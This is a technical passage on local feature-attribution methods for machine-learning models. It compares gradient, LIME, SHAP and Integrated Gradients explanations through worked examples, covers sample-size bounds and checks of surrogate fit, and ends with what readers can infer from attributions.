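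*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that a method's attributions for a linear model are fixed if it has three properties: completeness, zero credit for features that never affect the model, and attributions that add up when models do. At (2, 3), the first two properties force (10, 0) for $5x_1$ alone and (0, −6) for $-2x_2$ alone. The third then forces (10, −6) for $5x_1 - 2x_2$, whose weights are (5, −2). A method with these properties can match the weights only where each feature with a nonzero weight lies exactly one unit above its baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore fails tests of model recovery because it is complete.

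The products are in different units from the weights, so it is fairer to check them against each weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. All five methods pass that check on a linear model. Yeh and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from the same laboratory as the framework, scored methods against the weights of logistic regressions, which it treated as the correct explanations. On the home-equity credit data, the rank correlation with those weights was 1.000 for gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, 0.946 for LIME, and 0.291 for both Gradient × Input and SHAP. The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is odd, because with a zero baseline it ranks a logistic regression's features exactly as Gradient × Input does. The benchmark's version probably leaves out the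 final multiplication by the input. Predicting whether a method will pass therefore requires checking what the software computes.

Scoring against the weights also makes the correct explanation the same for every input, so that explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know what set one applicant apart from another.

### A sine wave that masks cannot identify

Han and colleagues consider masks unreliable for continuous inputs even with the modified loss. In their example, the model and the surrogate are both sums of sine waves, $\sin(w_1x_1) + \dots + \sin(w_dx_d)$. A mask leaves feature $i$ at its value $x_{0,i}$ or sets it to zero, so the fit depends on the wave at only those two points. The wave is zero at both if

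$$w_i\,x_{0,i} = n\pi$$

for some integer $n$. With $x_1 = 2$, the frequencies 0, π/2 and π all give zero with the feature present and zero with it absent, so masks can't distinguish them.

The paper gives the condition as an inequality, $|w_i| \ge n\pi/x_{0,i}$, which doesn't guarantee that the wave is zero. At $x_{0,i} = 2$, a frequency of 2 is greater than $\pi/2$, but $\sin(4)$ is about −0.76. Recovery still fails there because sine waves repeat, so a frequency of $2 + \pi$ produces the same value. One nonzero point never determines the frequency unless the surrogate class rules out high frequencies in advance. Continuous noise avoids this problem because two waves with different frequencies can't agree over a whole interval.

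None of the eight methods fits sine waves, so the example is about what the framework could do with other surrogates. A similar example exists for linear surrogates. If the model is $\sin(\pi x_1/2)$ and $x_1$ is 2, masking gives $x_1$ an attribution of zero, although the slope there is about −1.57.

### Advice for each type of input

For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the scaling methods with the modified loss. For binary inputs, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For other discrete inputs, such as counts, they recommend none of the eight and suggest designing a fit with discrete noise. Among the methods that suit the input type, the user should choose by neighborhood.

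The advice for continuous inputs assumes that the reader wants slopes. A loan officer who wants to divide a credit score among the entries of an application needs each slope multiplied by its input value, and can use the original versions of the methods.

The advice for binary inputs fails when a feature equals 0, because multiplying by a mask can turn a 1 into a 0 but not a 0 into a 1. At (1, 0), all the masking methods return (5, 0) for $5x_1 - 2x_2$ instead of (5, −2). They recover the model only if every feature equals 1. This doesn't matter for text when the features are the words a document contains. For a table of yes-or-no answers, the noise should flip 0s to 1s as well as 1s to 0s. A regression on the flipped inputs then returns (5, −2).

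The objection to using masks for counts is that they compare two late payments with none, without testing one or three. This matters for a curved model, but two values are enough to recover a linear one. The argument against masks for counts therefore also depends on the sine waves.

The advice doesn't cover tables that mix discrete and continuous features, as five of the seven real datasets in OpenXAI do. A squared-error fit can handle these tables because it needs no derivatives, so each feature can have its own kind of noise.

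### Methods the framework leaves out

Han and colleagues exclude several well-known methods. Their case is strongest for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, whose explanations hardly depend on the model and so can't approximate it. Both methods send a signal backward through the network, as in computing a gradient, but discard negative values at each ReLU. The resulting images are much sharper than gradient maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that for a three-layer image network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. DeconvNet behaves similarly once the network has max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region. On a trained network and a photograph of a tabby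 cat, neither method's map changed much when they explained a different class.

Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM and FullGrad in the same category, though with less justification. Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image using gradients at a late layer, and FullGrad combines the input's gradient with terms for the network's biases. The argument against them comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can completely change the logits' gradients. For example, if the logits are $5x_1 - 2x_2$ and 0, adding $100x_1$ to both changes the first logit's gradient from (5, −2) to (105, −2).

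This objection applies equally to plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret name alongside Grad-CAM and FullGrad, yet the framework keeps both. The problem comes from the choice of output, and explaining the probability avoids it. Grad-CAM also depends on the model, since its maps changed when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomized the weights. A better reason to leave Grad-CAM out is that it scores regions of an internal layer, and nobody has shown that these scores are the weights of a surrogate fitted to the input features.

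The objection to DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Both methods pass credit backward from the output using their own rules in place of derivatives. Guided backpropagation has the same defect and illustrates it simply. For $5x_1 - 2x_2$ written as one linear layer, it returns (5, −2). The same function can be built from ReLUs, because $x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. On that network, at (2, 3), guided backpropagation discards the negative signal for $x_2$ and returns (5, 0). A function approximation must depend only on the function, so excluding DeepLIFT and LRP is right in general.

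But it is too broad for some networks. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP, a common version of LRP, equals Gradient × Input when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, so in those networks it is as much a local fit as Gradient × Input is. They also found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients closely, though not in networks that multiply features together. For $\max(0, x_1 - 1)\cdot\max(0, x_2)$ at (2, 3), their formula for DeepLIFT gives (3, 3), which adds up to twice the output of 3. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses a different framework, which describes LRP and DeepLIFT by how each divides up the terms of a Taylor expansion.

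The remaining excluded method is unsigned gradients, which give only the size of each slope. For the linear model they give (5, 2), and a loss that compares sizes is zero for this wrong surrogate. Han and colleagues correctly reject that loss as invalid, but they keep the five methods that use the $g(\xi)$ loss, which breaks the same rule. Unsigned gradients can still be useful. Smilkov and colleagues found that they gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where the sign of a slope may only reflect whether a ball is darker or lighter than its background.

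### The two checks of 2022

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju tested the equivalences by computing each explanation twice, once with the software library Captum and once by fitting a surrogate. They used the same seven methods as in their perturbation tests, again with 100 test points for each model. Each fit used 1,000 perturbations, 80% for training and the rest for testing. The Captum methods that rely on sampling also used 1,000 perturbations. The code is published.

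For a three-layer network on the life-expectancy data, each fit was very close to the library's version of the same method. The Integrated Gradients fits approached Gradient × Input as the range of scaling narrowed toward 1, just as the SmoothGrad fits approached the gradient. Results for the other models were similar. Algebra guarantees most of these matches, so the check is mainly evidence that the code is right and that 1,000 perturbations were enough for these small models.

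Gradients and SmoothGrad also formed one cluster, and the other five methods formed a second. Han and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the difference in units alone would produce it. For $5x_1 - 2x_2$ at (2, 3), the sum of the absolute differences between two methods' attributions is 0 within each cluster and 9 across clusters.

The other check tested whether the methods recover the model. On a linear regression for life expectancy, gradients and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, and the other five methods returned the weights times the input, as expected from the algebra.

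They report similar results for a logistic regression on the credit data, but there the answer depends on whether one explains the log-odds or the probability. The log-odds are linear, so everything above applies to them, but the probability is nonlinear. If $5x_1 - 2x_2$ is the log-odds, the probability at (2, 3) is 0.982 and its gradient is about (0.088, −0.035), which is proportional to the weights but only 1.8% of their size. KernelSHAP gives about (0.74, −0.26) for the probability, which isn't proportional to (10, −6). Recovering the weights from probabilities would take a logistic surrogate.

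### From a linear model to a nonlinear one

Passing this test on a linear model is weak evidence that a method works on a nonlinear one. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both pass because, as Nie and colleagues note, they reduce to the gradient when a network has no ReLUs. Yet the framework excludes both methods for ignoring the model.

If a method that relies on outputs passes the test on a linear model, its attributions will also be approximately correct on nearly linear models. Suppose a model's output always stays within $\delta$ of a linear model's. Occlusion and KernelSHAP average differences between outputs, so each attribution is within $2\delta$ of the one they would give for the linear model. C-LIME's weights are within about $0.8\delta/\sigma$ of the linear model's weights, where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise.

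Gradients have no such guarantee. The function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.1 of $x$, but its slope at zero is 11 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients can have the same problem. Adding $0.1\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ to any model changes its output by at most 0.1, but changes the attribution at (1, 1) by (10, −10).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related bound for features scaled from 0 to 1. It applies to methods that have their three properties and whose attributions change at most in proportion to changes in the model's outputs. The attributions from such a method differ from the slope times the distance to the baseline by at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. KernelSHAP meets these conditions, but Integrated Gradients doesn't, as the ripple shows, even though Taimeskhanov and Garreau present the result as a generalization of earlier findings about Integrated Gradients.

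A harder test uses nonlinear models for which the right answer is known. OpenXAI generates data in well-separated clusters, each with its own set of relevant features, and trains a model on them. It treats the relevant features as the correct explanation, on the grounds that any accurate model must have learned them. But an accurate model could still have small ripples along an irrelevant feature, because accuracy doesn't control slopes. The benchmark would then penalize a gradient that correctly highlighted that feature. Writing the test function by hand, as with $x_1^2x_2$, avoids this problem because one can work out the exact answer for each neighborhood and loss.

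## How many perturbations to draw, and how to check the fit

Two kinds of error can make a fitted explanation inaccurate. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of perturbations and shrinks as that number grows. Approximation error remains even with unlimited perturbations, because the surrogate is too simple to match the model's behavior over the neighborhood.

The running example has both. With Gaussian noise of width 1 around (2, 3), the best linear fit to $x_1^2x_2$ has weights (12, 5). A C-LIME run with 100 perturbations typically misses these weights by about 1.2 and 0.85, and a run with 10,000 misses them by a tenth as much. But even the exact weights leave a typical error of 6 in the output, because a plane can't follow the curve. Only a different neighborhood or a different surrogate would reduce that error:

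| Width σ | Best weights | Typical error in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (12, 4.01) | 0.06 | 0.998 |
| 1 | (12, 5) | 6 | 0.82 |
| 2 | (12, 8) | 26 | 0.55 |
| 3 | (12, 13) | 65 | 0.40 |

R² measures what share of the output's variance over the neighborhood the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that predicts no better than a constant.

### Bounds for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

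Agarwal and colleagues prove how many draws are enough to bring the sampling error below a chosen size ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, if the model's gradient is never longer than $M$ and there are $d$ features, it is enough to have

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}.$$

The theorem leaves the constant $C$ unspecified. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of draws needed, as it does when estimating any average by sampling. The number of features and the failure probability δ have little effect on this number because they appear inside a logarithm. The width of the noise doesn't appear because $M$ already limits how much the gradients can vary.

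For C-LIME, the model's output must lie between −1 and 1, and the bound is

$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\; \epsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x_0\rVert,\; \lVert x_0\rVert,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

The number of features also appears outside the logarithm in the C-LIME bound. If nothing else changes, going from 10 features to 1,000 with δ = 0.05 multiplies that bound by about 190, compared with about 1.9 for the SmoothGrad bound.

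The smallest of the four terms in the denominator determines the bound on the number of draws. When the smallest term is $\epsilon\sigma^2$, halving the noise width $\sigma$ multiplies the number of draws by 16, because C-LIME estimates a slope by dividing changes in output by changes in input, and a small divisor magnifies any error. When the smallest term is $1/\sigma^2$, the noise is already so wide that widening it further requires more draws.

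The two terms with $\lVert x_0\rVert$, the input's distance from the origin, appear because the proof uses raw inputs instead of centering them on $x_0$. They make the bound infinite for an applicant who is exactly average on every standardized feature, although that applicant is no harder to explain than any other. If the linear model includes a fitted constant, moving the origin doesn't change the weights, so the distance shouldn't matter.

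Fitting to gradients takes fewer draws than fitting to outputs because each gradient contains a slope for every feature, while each output is a single number. If the model is linear, one gradient gives the exact weights, but C-LIME, which fits to outputs, needs at least $d + 1$ of them. For a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is more than 150,000 runs of the model.

In practice, SmoothGrad and C-LIME needed far fewer perturbations than the bounds suggest. The bankruptcy data that Agarwal and colleagues used has 15 standardized features, so a typical input is about 3.9 units from the origin. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the C-LIME bound is about 130,000 times its unknown constant. But the two methods agreed closely after about 100 perturbations, and the differences between SmoothGrad's attributions for neighboring inputs stopped shrinking at about 200.

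The experiments also contradicted the bound's prediction that narrower noise slows convergence. Both methods converged faster as the noise variance fell from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the mismatch, and the running example supports this. Reducing the noise width from 1 to 0.1 cuts C-LIME's typical error in the weight of $x_1$ from 1.2 to 0.12 with 100 draws. The model is smooth, so its deviation from linearity, which disturbs the regression, shrinks faster than the noise width. For a model with a jump at the input, the sampling error does grow as the noise narrows, as the bound predicts.

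A short trial run is a better guide to the number of draws needed than either bound. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of draws, so if 100 draws give a standard error of 1.2, reaching 0.1 takes about 148 times as many. At width 1, estimating the weight of $x_1$ to that precision takes about 14,800 outputs with C-LIME, or 5,600 gradients with SmoothGrad.

### Why LIME's runs disagree

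Tan and colleagues explained the same photograph twice with LIME, changing only the random seed. Each run used 16,384 masks, but the two sets of top superpixels had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For an image with 40 superpixels, two random sets of 20 have an index of about 0.33, so 0.4 can be close to chance.

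The cause is the weighting. With Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, a mask that removes $k$ superpixels has a weight of $e^{-16k}$. LIME keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability. In an image with 20 superpixels, a typical mask therefore removes ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A mask that removes one has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Masks that remove at most one occur about twice in 100,000 draws, so a sample of 16,384 masks will probably contain none.

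LIME also penalizes large coefficients in the surrogate. When nearly every mask has a negligible weight, the squared error adds almost nothing to the loss, so the penalty dominates and pushes all the attributions toward zero. Each additional removal divides a mask's weight by about nine million, so the tiny differences between attributions depend on the few masks that happened to remove the least. Another random seed produces different masks and a different ranking.

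Tan and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately. Removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, while removing the weights helped much more at narrow widths. The main problem is therefore that the weights discard most of the sample. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \pi_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of mask $i$. It equals the number of masks if all the weights are equal and falls to 1 if one mask has all the weight. With 20 superpixels, 1,000 masks are worth about 990 at width 5 and about 21 at width 1. At width 0.25, even 16,384 masks are worth only about three on average.

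This collapse depends on Euclidean distance, which Tan and colleagues selected explicitly. With the default cosine distance, most of the sample counts.

### Drawing masks from the weighted distribution

GLIME-Binomial fixes this by building the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with the probability that matches LIME's kernel and gives every mask a weight of 1, whereas LIME draws masks uniformly and then discounts most of them. Without a penalty, both methods approach the same attribution as the number of masks grows. In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each, LIME's top-20 lists had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 at a kernel width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 masks. GLIME-Binomial gave stable lists with 200 to 400 masks.

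Tan and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$ is enough for LIME and that $d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is enough for GLIME-Binomial, with the same dependence on ε and δ. They conclude from these upper bounds that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster, but LIME might need far fewer masks than its bound. The effective sample size gives a more direct comparison. With 20 superpixels, it implies that LIME needs about 48 times as many masks as GLIME-Binomial at width 1 and practically no more at width 5. GLIME-Binomial's advantage still grows exponentially with the number of features, but it is much smaller than the ratio of the bounds.

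Stability can also be misleading. With 1,024 masks, GLIME-Binomial's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.998 at width 0.25, compared with 0.725 at width 1. But at width 0.25, GLIME-Binomial almost never removes a superpixel. For an image with 50 superpixels, nearly every run would query only the original photograph, so the lists would agree without showing which superpixels affect the model's output.

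*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) found GLIME less stable than LIME on five of six datasets. On data about criminal defendants, for example, the Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.635 for GLIME and 0.772 for LIME. The comparison used a width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$. At that width, the exponential kernel gives a weight of about 0.41 to a mask that removes half the features, so LIME does not suffer the collapse that GLIME fixes.

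Tan and colleagues also measured fit. With 2,048 samples, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, which means that its surrogate was nearly constant. Every version of GLIME had a higher R² than LIME. For the versions that add noise to the image, the higher R² partly reflects a smaller neighborhood, because the noisy images stay much closer to the original than LIME's masked images do, and a linear fit is easier there. In the opening table, shrinking the neighborhood is enough to raise R² from 0.40 to 0.998.

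### A procedure for checking a fit

The user should therefore choose the neighborhood first, setting the noise, width, baseline and loss to suit the question before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can always improve R² by asking about smaller changes.

The next step is to split the perturbations, fit the surrogate to one part and measure its error on the rest. The error on the part used for fitting understates the error on new perturbations. Suppose we fit C-LIME to the perturbations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the earlier example. The surrogate's mean squared error is 2.25 on those four points but 39.25 on fresh Gaussian noise of width 1. Approximation error accounts for 36 of this, and the poor sample accounts for the remaining 3.25.

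As a rough guide, fitting $p$ coefficients to $n$ perturbations lowers the fitting error by a fraction $p/n$ and raises the held-out error by about the same fraction. With 20 features, a constant and 100 perturbations, the fitting error is about a fifth too low and the held-out error about a fifth too high. With 5,000 perturbations, the difference is negligible. If the fit weights its perturbations, the held-out error should use the same weights. For masks over ten or fewer features, one can avoid sampling error altogether by running every combination, of which there are at most 1,024.

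The user should repeat the whole procedure with new seeds and record the standard deviation of every weight, because a single held-out error doesn't show how much each attribution varies. Overlap between the runs' top features is less informative because features can tie. LIME with fair coins gives both features of the running example exactly 6, so sampling error decides which one comes first, and two accurate runs can name different top features.

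The last check is to vary the width and see whether the conclusion changes. In the running example, $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$ at width 3, which a reader who sees only one width wouldn't know.

Each problem has its own signature:

| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error well above fitting error | Too few perturbations for the number of weights | Draw more, or group features |
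| Both errors high and similar, seeds agree | The surrogate is too simple for the neighborhood | Narrow the question, or use another surrogate |
| Attributions and R² near zero, ranking changes with the seed | A few perturbations have most of the weight, or the penalty dominates | Sample from the weighted distribution, or reduce the penalty |
| Seeds agree, output hardly changes | The perturbations barely alter the input | Inspect the perturbations, and widen them if the question allows |
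| Seeds agree, ranking changes with the width | The model behaves differently at different distances | Report several widths |

When the output is almost constant over the neighborhood, the surrogate may have a low R² even if it predicts every output to within a tiny amount, so the error is worth reporting in the output's own units as well.

Held-out error measures the fit only inside the neighborhood, so a low error doesn't show that the approximation holds outside it. It also isn't a fair way to compare methods, because testing on one method's perturbations favors that method.

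### When more draws stop helping

Plotting the error against the number of perturbations separates sampling error from approximation error. The curve falls as sampling error shrinks, then levels off at a height determined by the approximation error.

Koriche and colleagues drew such curves for their method, which limits an explanation to five nonzero weights. They varied the number of perturbations from 100 to 100,000 and measured relevance error, the average difference from the original input's prediction among inputs that the explanation can't distinguish from the original. The curves leveled off at 1,000 perturbations for California house prices and student grades, and at 5,000 for census incomes and criminal defendants. With 5,000 perturbations, the surrogate's held-out error was within 0.005 of its fitting error across all 16 of their datasets, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the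 two classes.

Their theoretical guarantee for the faster of their two algorithms is far more conservative, requiring about $10^{11}$ perturbations on the census data for a tolerance of 0.01. The guarantee has to hold for every possible five-feature explanation at once, although the user needs it only for the one the algorithm returns.

LIME's relevance error stayed roughly the same as the number of perturbations grew. On the census data and the data on criminal defendants, it was no lower with 100,000 perturbations than with 500. On all four datasets, the method of Koriche and colleagues had a lower error with 100 perturbations than LIME had with 100,000. More sampling can't eliminate this difference, which comes from how each method selects its five conditions and fits their weights.

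### Choosing perturbations instead of drawing them at random

When each run of the model is expensive, it can pay to choose the perturbations. EAGLE, the method of Chugh and colleagues, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives an uncertainty for each weight along with its value. A matrix $V$ records how uncertain the weights are in each direction. The method then looks for the candidate perturbation $z$ with the largest

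$$\pi(z)\; z^\top V z.$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ favors candidates close to the input, and $z^\top V z$ favors those that would reduce the uncertainty most. If the perturbations so far have mostly changed an applicant's income, the next ones will mostly change other entries. In the experiments, EAGLE started with ten random perturbations and then repeatedly chose the best ten of 1,000 candidates, up to a total of 500 perturbations.

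EAGLE's top five features were more consistent across runs than LIME's on all six datasets. For example, the Jaccard index rose from 0.645 to 0.775 on German credit data and from 0.704 to 0.825 on ImageNet. Compared with BayesLIME, an earlier method that chooses perturbations by predicted uncertainty, EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer queries to reduce overall uncertainty by the same amount, and 52% to 88% fewer to give equally consistent signs and rankings. The result for signs and rankings is stronger evidence, because EAGLE's selection rule directly targets overall uncertainty.

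These comparisons hold the number of queries fixed, not the running time. On the data about criminal defendants, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.16 seconds with EAGLE, 14.56 with BayesLIME and 0.113 with LIME. Judging by its times at smaller budgets, LIME could have drawn about 40,000 perturbations in the 8 seconds EAGLE took. Active selection is therefore worthwhile when a query is slow or costs money, but not for a small random forest on the user's own computer.

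Choosing perturbations can also change the answer. The matrix $V$ depends on the perturbations already tried but not on the model's outputs, so the rule can't respond to where the model curves. For a straight-line fit on the interval from −1 to 1 with equal weights, the two ends are the most informative points. A line through $x^3$ at those ends has a slope of 1, while a squared-error fit to uniform draws has a slope of 0.6. Chugh and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the model is linear apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover this case.

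The paper's claim that the required number of queries grows only linearly with the number of features, $d$, also relies on a hidden quantity, κ. It assumes that each query adds at least κ to the information about the least-known direction. Each perturbation has a length of at most 1, and its information is split among $d$ directions, so κ can't exceed $1/d$. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as $d^2$.

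*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) moves the perturbations to the model's decision boundary. It adds noise to the input, alters each noisy copy just enough to change its predicted class, then alters it again to change the class back. The two altered points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to many such pairs gives the explanation. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and network. However, it changes the neighborhood rather than sampling LIME's more efficiently. For a rejected applicant far from the boundary, it describes what separates approvals from rejections at the boundary, and the slopes at the applicant's own position may be quite different.

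We can improve KernelSHAP without changing the neighborhood by also running the complement of each mask we draw. The complement keeps exactly the features that the mask removes, and the Shapley kernel gives both the same weight. In the running example, the model outputs 0 on the mask (1, 0). If we fit only that mask and require the attributions to sum to 12, we get (0, 12). Adding its complement (0, 1), on which the model also outputs 0, gives the correct (6, 6).

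The reason is that a product of two mask entries becomes linear when we subtract its value at the complement:

$$\xi_1\xi_2 - (1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2) = \xi_1 + \xi_2 - 1.$$

If features interact only in pairs, the paired regression has no approximation error that could affect the weights, so it returns the exact Shapley values once there are enough different masks to determine them. Interactions among three or more features still cause sampling error.

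### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses feature attributions:

- **The question:** the model and the output being explained; what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the values; the baseline.
- **The method:** the perturbation distribution or other definition of absence; the path or sampling design; the mathematical properties that the method satisfies; the number of samples, the seeds and the variance.
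- **The evidence:** a sanity check, such as randomizing the model's weights; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply.

They also recommend checking each method's sampling error before reporting that two methods disagree. Once the outputs, features and baselines match, one should compare each method's result with its result from a run with more samples. If the difference between the methods is no larger than either one's sampling error, there is no disagreement to explain.

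The ten items don't include the loss, the penalty or whether the surrogate has a constant term, all of which changed the attributions in earlier examples. For a fitted explanation, these settings belong in the report along with the held-out error.

For the running example, such a report could be short. C-LIME explains the output of $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3) under independent Gaussian noise of width 1, using squared error, a fitted constant and no penalty. With 14,800 perturbations, the weights (± one standard error) are 12.0 ± 0.1 for $x_1$ and 5.0 ± 0.07 for $x_2$. On held-out perturbations, the typical error is 6 and R² is 0.82. At width 2, the weight of $x_2$ rises to 8.

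## What a fitted explanation lets its reader conclude

A loan applicant usually sees only the attributions and can't run the model again to check them. Suppose the prediction at (2, 3) is 12, the output at the baseline (0, 0) is 0, and the KernelSHAP values are (6, 6). All of these models fit that description:

| Model | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Slope along x₁ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
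| $3x_1 + 2x_2$ | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 3 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (6, 6) | (8, 4) | 12 |
| $6x_1x_2 - 2x_1^2x_2$ | (6, 6) | (2, 10) | −6 |

A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output of two of these models and lowers the output of the third. A reader can conclude from the KernelSHAP values only that the model gives the same output at (2, 0) as at (0, 3). Integrated Gradients gives different attributions for the three models, but the attribution to $x_1$ is positive in all of them.

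### Opposite slopes, same attribution

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x_0) - f(x')$, the change in output between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x_0$. The slope at $x_0$ therefore makes no difference to Integrated Gradients or any other complete method. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, $6x$ and $\min(18x,\; 24 - 6x)$ both get an attribution of 12, because both rise from 0 to 12 between those points. But the second model peaks at 18 at $x = 1$ and is decreasing at the input, while the first is increasing there.

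Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, build a general result on this by treating the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The reader uses some rule to decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near $x_0$. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" across all models whose output falls. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" across all models whose output rises. A reader who ignores the attribution and answers "falls" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which sum to 1.

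No rule based on a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can guarantee that its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1. (Linear means that when two models are added, their attributions add too.) Suppose a rule outputs "falls" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 12. Both models above have that attribution, so the rule's sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

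With more features, the two models can be sums of single-feature functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then attribute to each feature the change in its own function, so the same construction works for each feature separately.

The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, such as piecewise linear functions or ReLU networks. The baseline must also lie outside the region that the question is about, so that the model's behavior can change between that region and the baseline.

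For the same reason, the attribution doesn't show whether a model uses a feature at all near the input. The function $x^2 - 2x$ is 0 at both 0 and 2, so with a baseline of 0 its attribution at 2 is zero, although its slope there is 2. The attribution can also be large when the model is flat around the input, for example because its output has leveled off.

The theorem shows that a reader can't infer local behavior from attribution methods that have a small set of reasonable properties. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarize the theorem as showing that no method can have them all at once.

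The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not establish how often trained models behave like the bent one. The local-fit view makes the theorem less surprising, because the neighborhoods of Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP extend to the baseline. The attribution of 12 is exactly right for someone asking how the prediction differs from the baseline output.

### Gradients and direct queries

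The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't limit the gradient when the question is whether an infinitesimal change raises or lowers the output, because the gradient's sign gives the answer. The sign doesn't settle the question for a change of fixed size. For example, two models can both have a slope of 6 at $x = 2$, with one rising steadily and the other turning down at 2.01. A reader can't determine from the gradient which of them has the higher output at 2.5.

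Anyone who can run the model can find out by running it at 2.5. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the question is precise, repeated evaluations of the model can do better than complicated attribution methods. One query is enough to tell an applicant whether another \$5,000 of income would change the decision.

Broader questions require more queries and an assumption about the model. If the slope of a one-feature model never exceeds 20, evaluating it every 0.05 units determines its output everywhere to within 0.5. A grid of ten values for each of ten features would take ten billion queries, so this approach only works for questions about a few features or a few specific changes.

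*VARSHAP* (2025) acknowledges that SHAP depends on the model's behavior far from the input, and responds to the theorem by attributing the variance of the output over a local neighborhood instead. This makes the attribution local, but variance has no sign. With one feature, slopes of 6 and −6 would get the same value, so the method can help show whether a feature matters nearby but not whether to raise or lower it.

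### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally whether the reader can learn anything about the model from the explanation beyond what the prediction already shows. They start from a class of models that the reader considers possible. The reader first keeps only the models that agree with the prediction at $x_0$, then, of those, only the models that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this final set is strictly less complex than the set left by the prediction alone.

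Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Suppose we draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the data distribution and toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. A model's score is the average over the inputs of its output times the label, which is high when the outputs have the same signs as the labels. The Rademacher complexity of the set is the best score any of its models reaches on a draw of inputs and labels, averaged over all draws.

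Suppose we know that a model is a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, with a slope between −1 and 1, and that it predicts 0 at 0. For one random input $x$, the best such line has a slope of 1 or −1, whichever suits the label, and scores $|x|$. The average score is 1/2, which is the complexity of this set of lines. Knowing the gradient leaves only one line and reduces the complexity to 0, so the gradient is informative.

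The gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The random inputs almost never fall exactly on $x_0$, so a function that fits all the labels can be bent in a tiny region around $x_0$ to have the required gradient. The models with that gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set can. The same is true of models that are linear except for tiny ripples, like $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$.

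Limiting the size of the slope doesn't by itself make the gradient informative. Suppose no slope exceeds 20. From the prediction alone, we then know that the output 0.1 away lies within 2 of it, and the gradient doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately. If we also know that the slope changes at a rate of at most 10, the output lies within 0.05 of the tangent. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when both limits hold.

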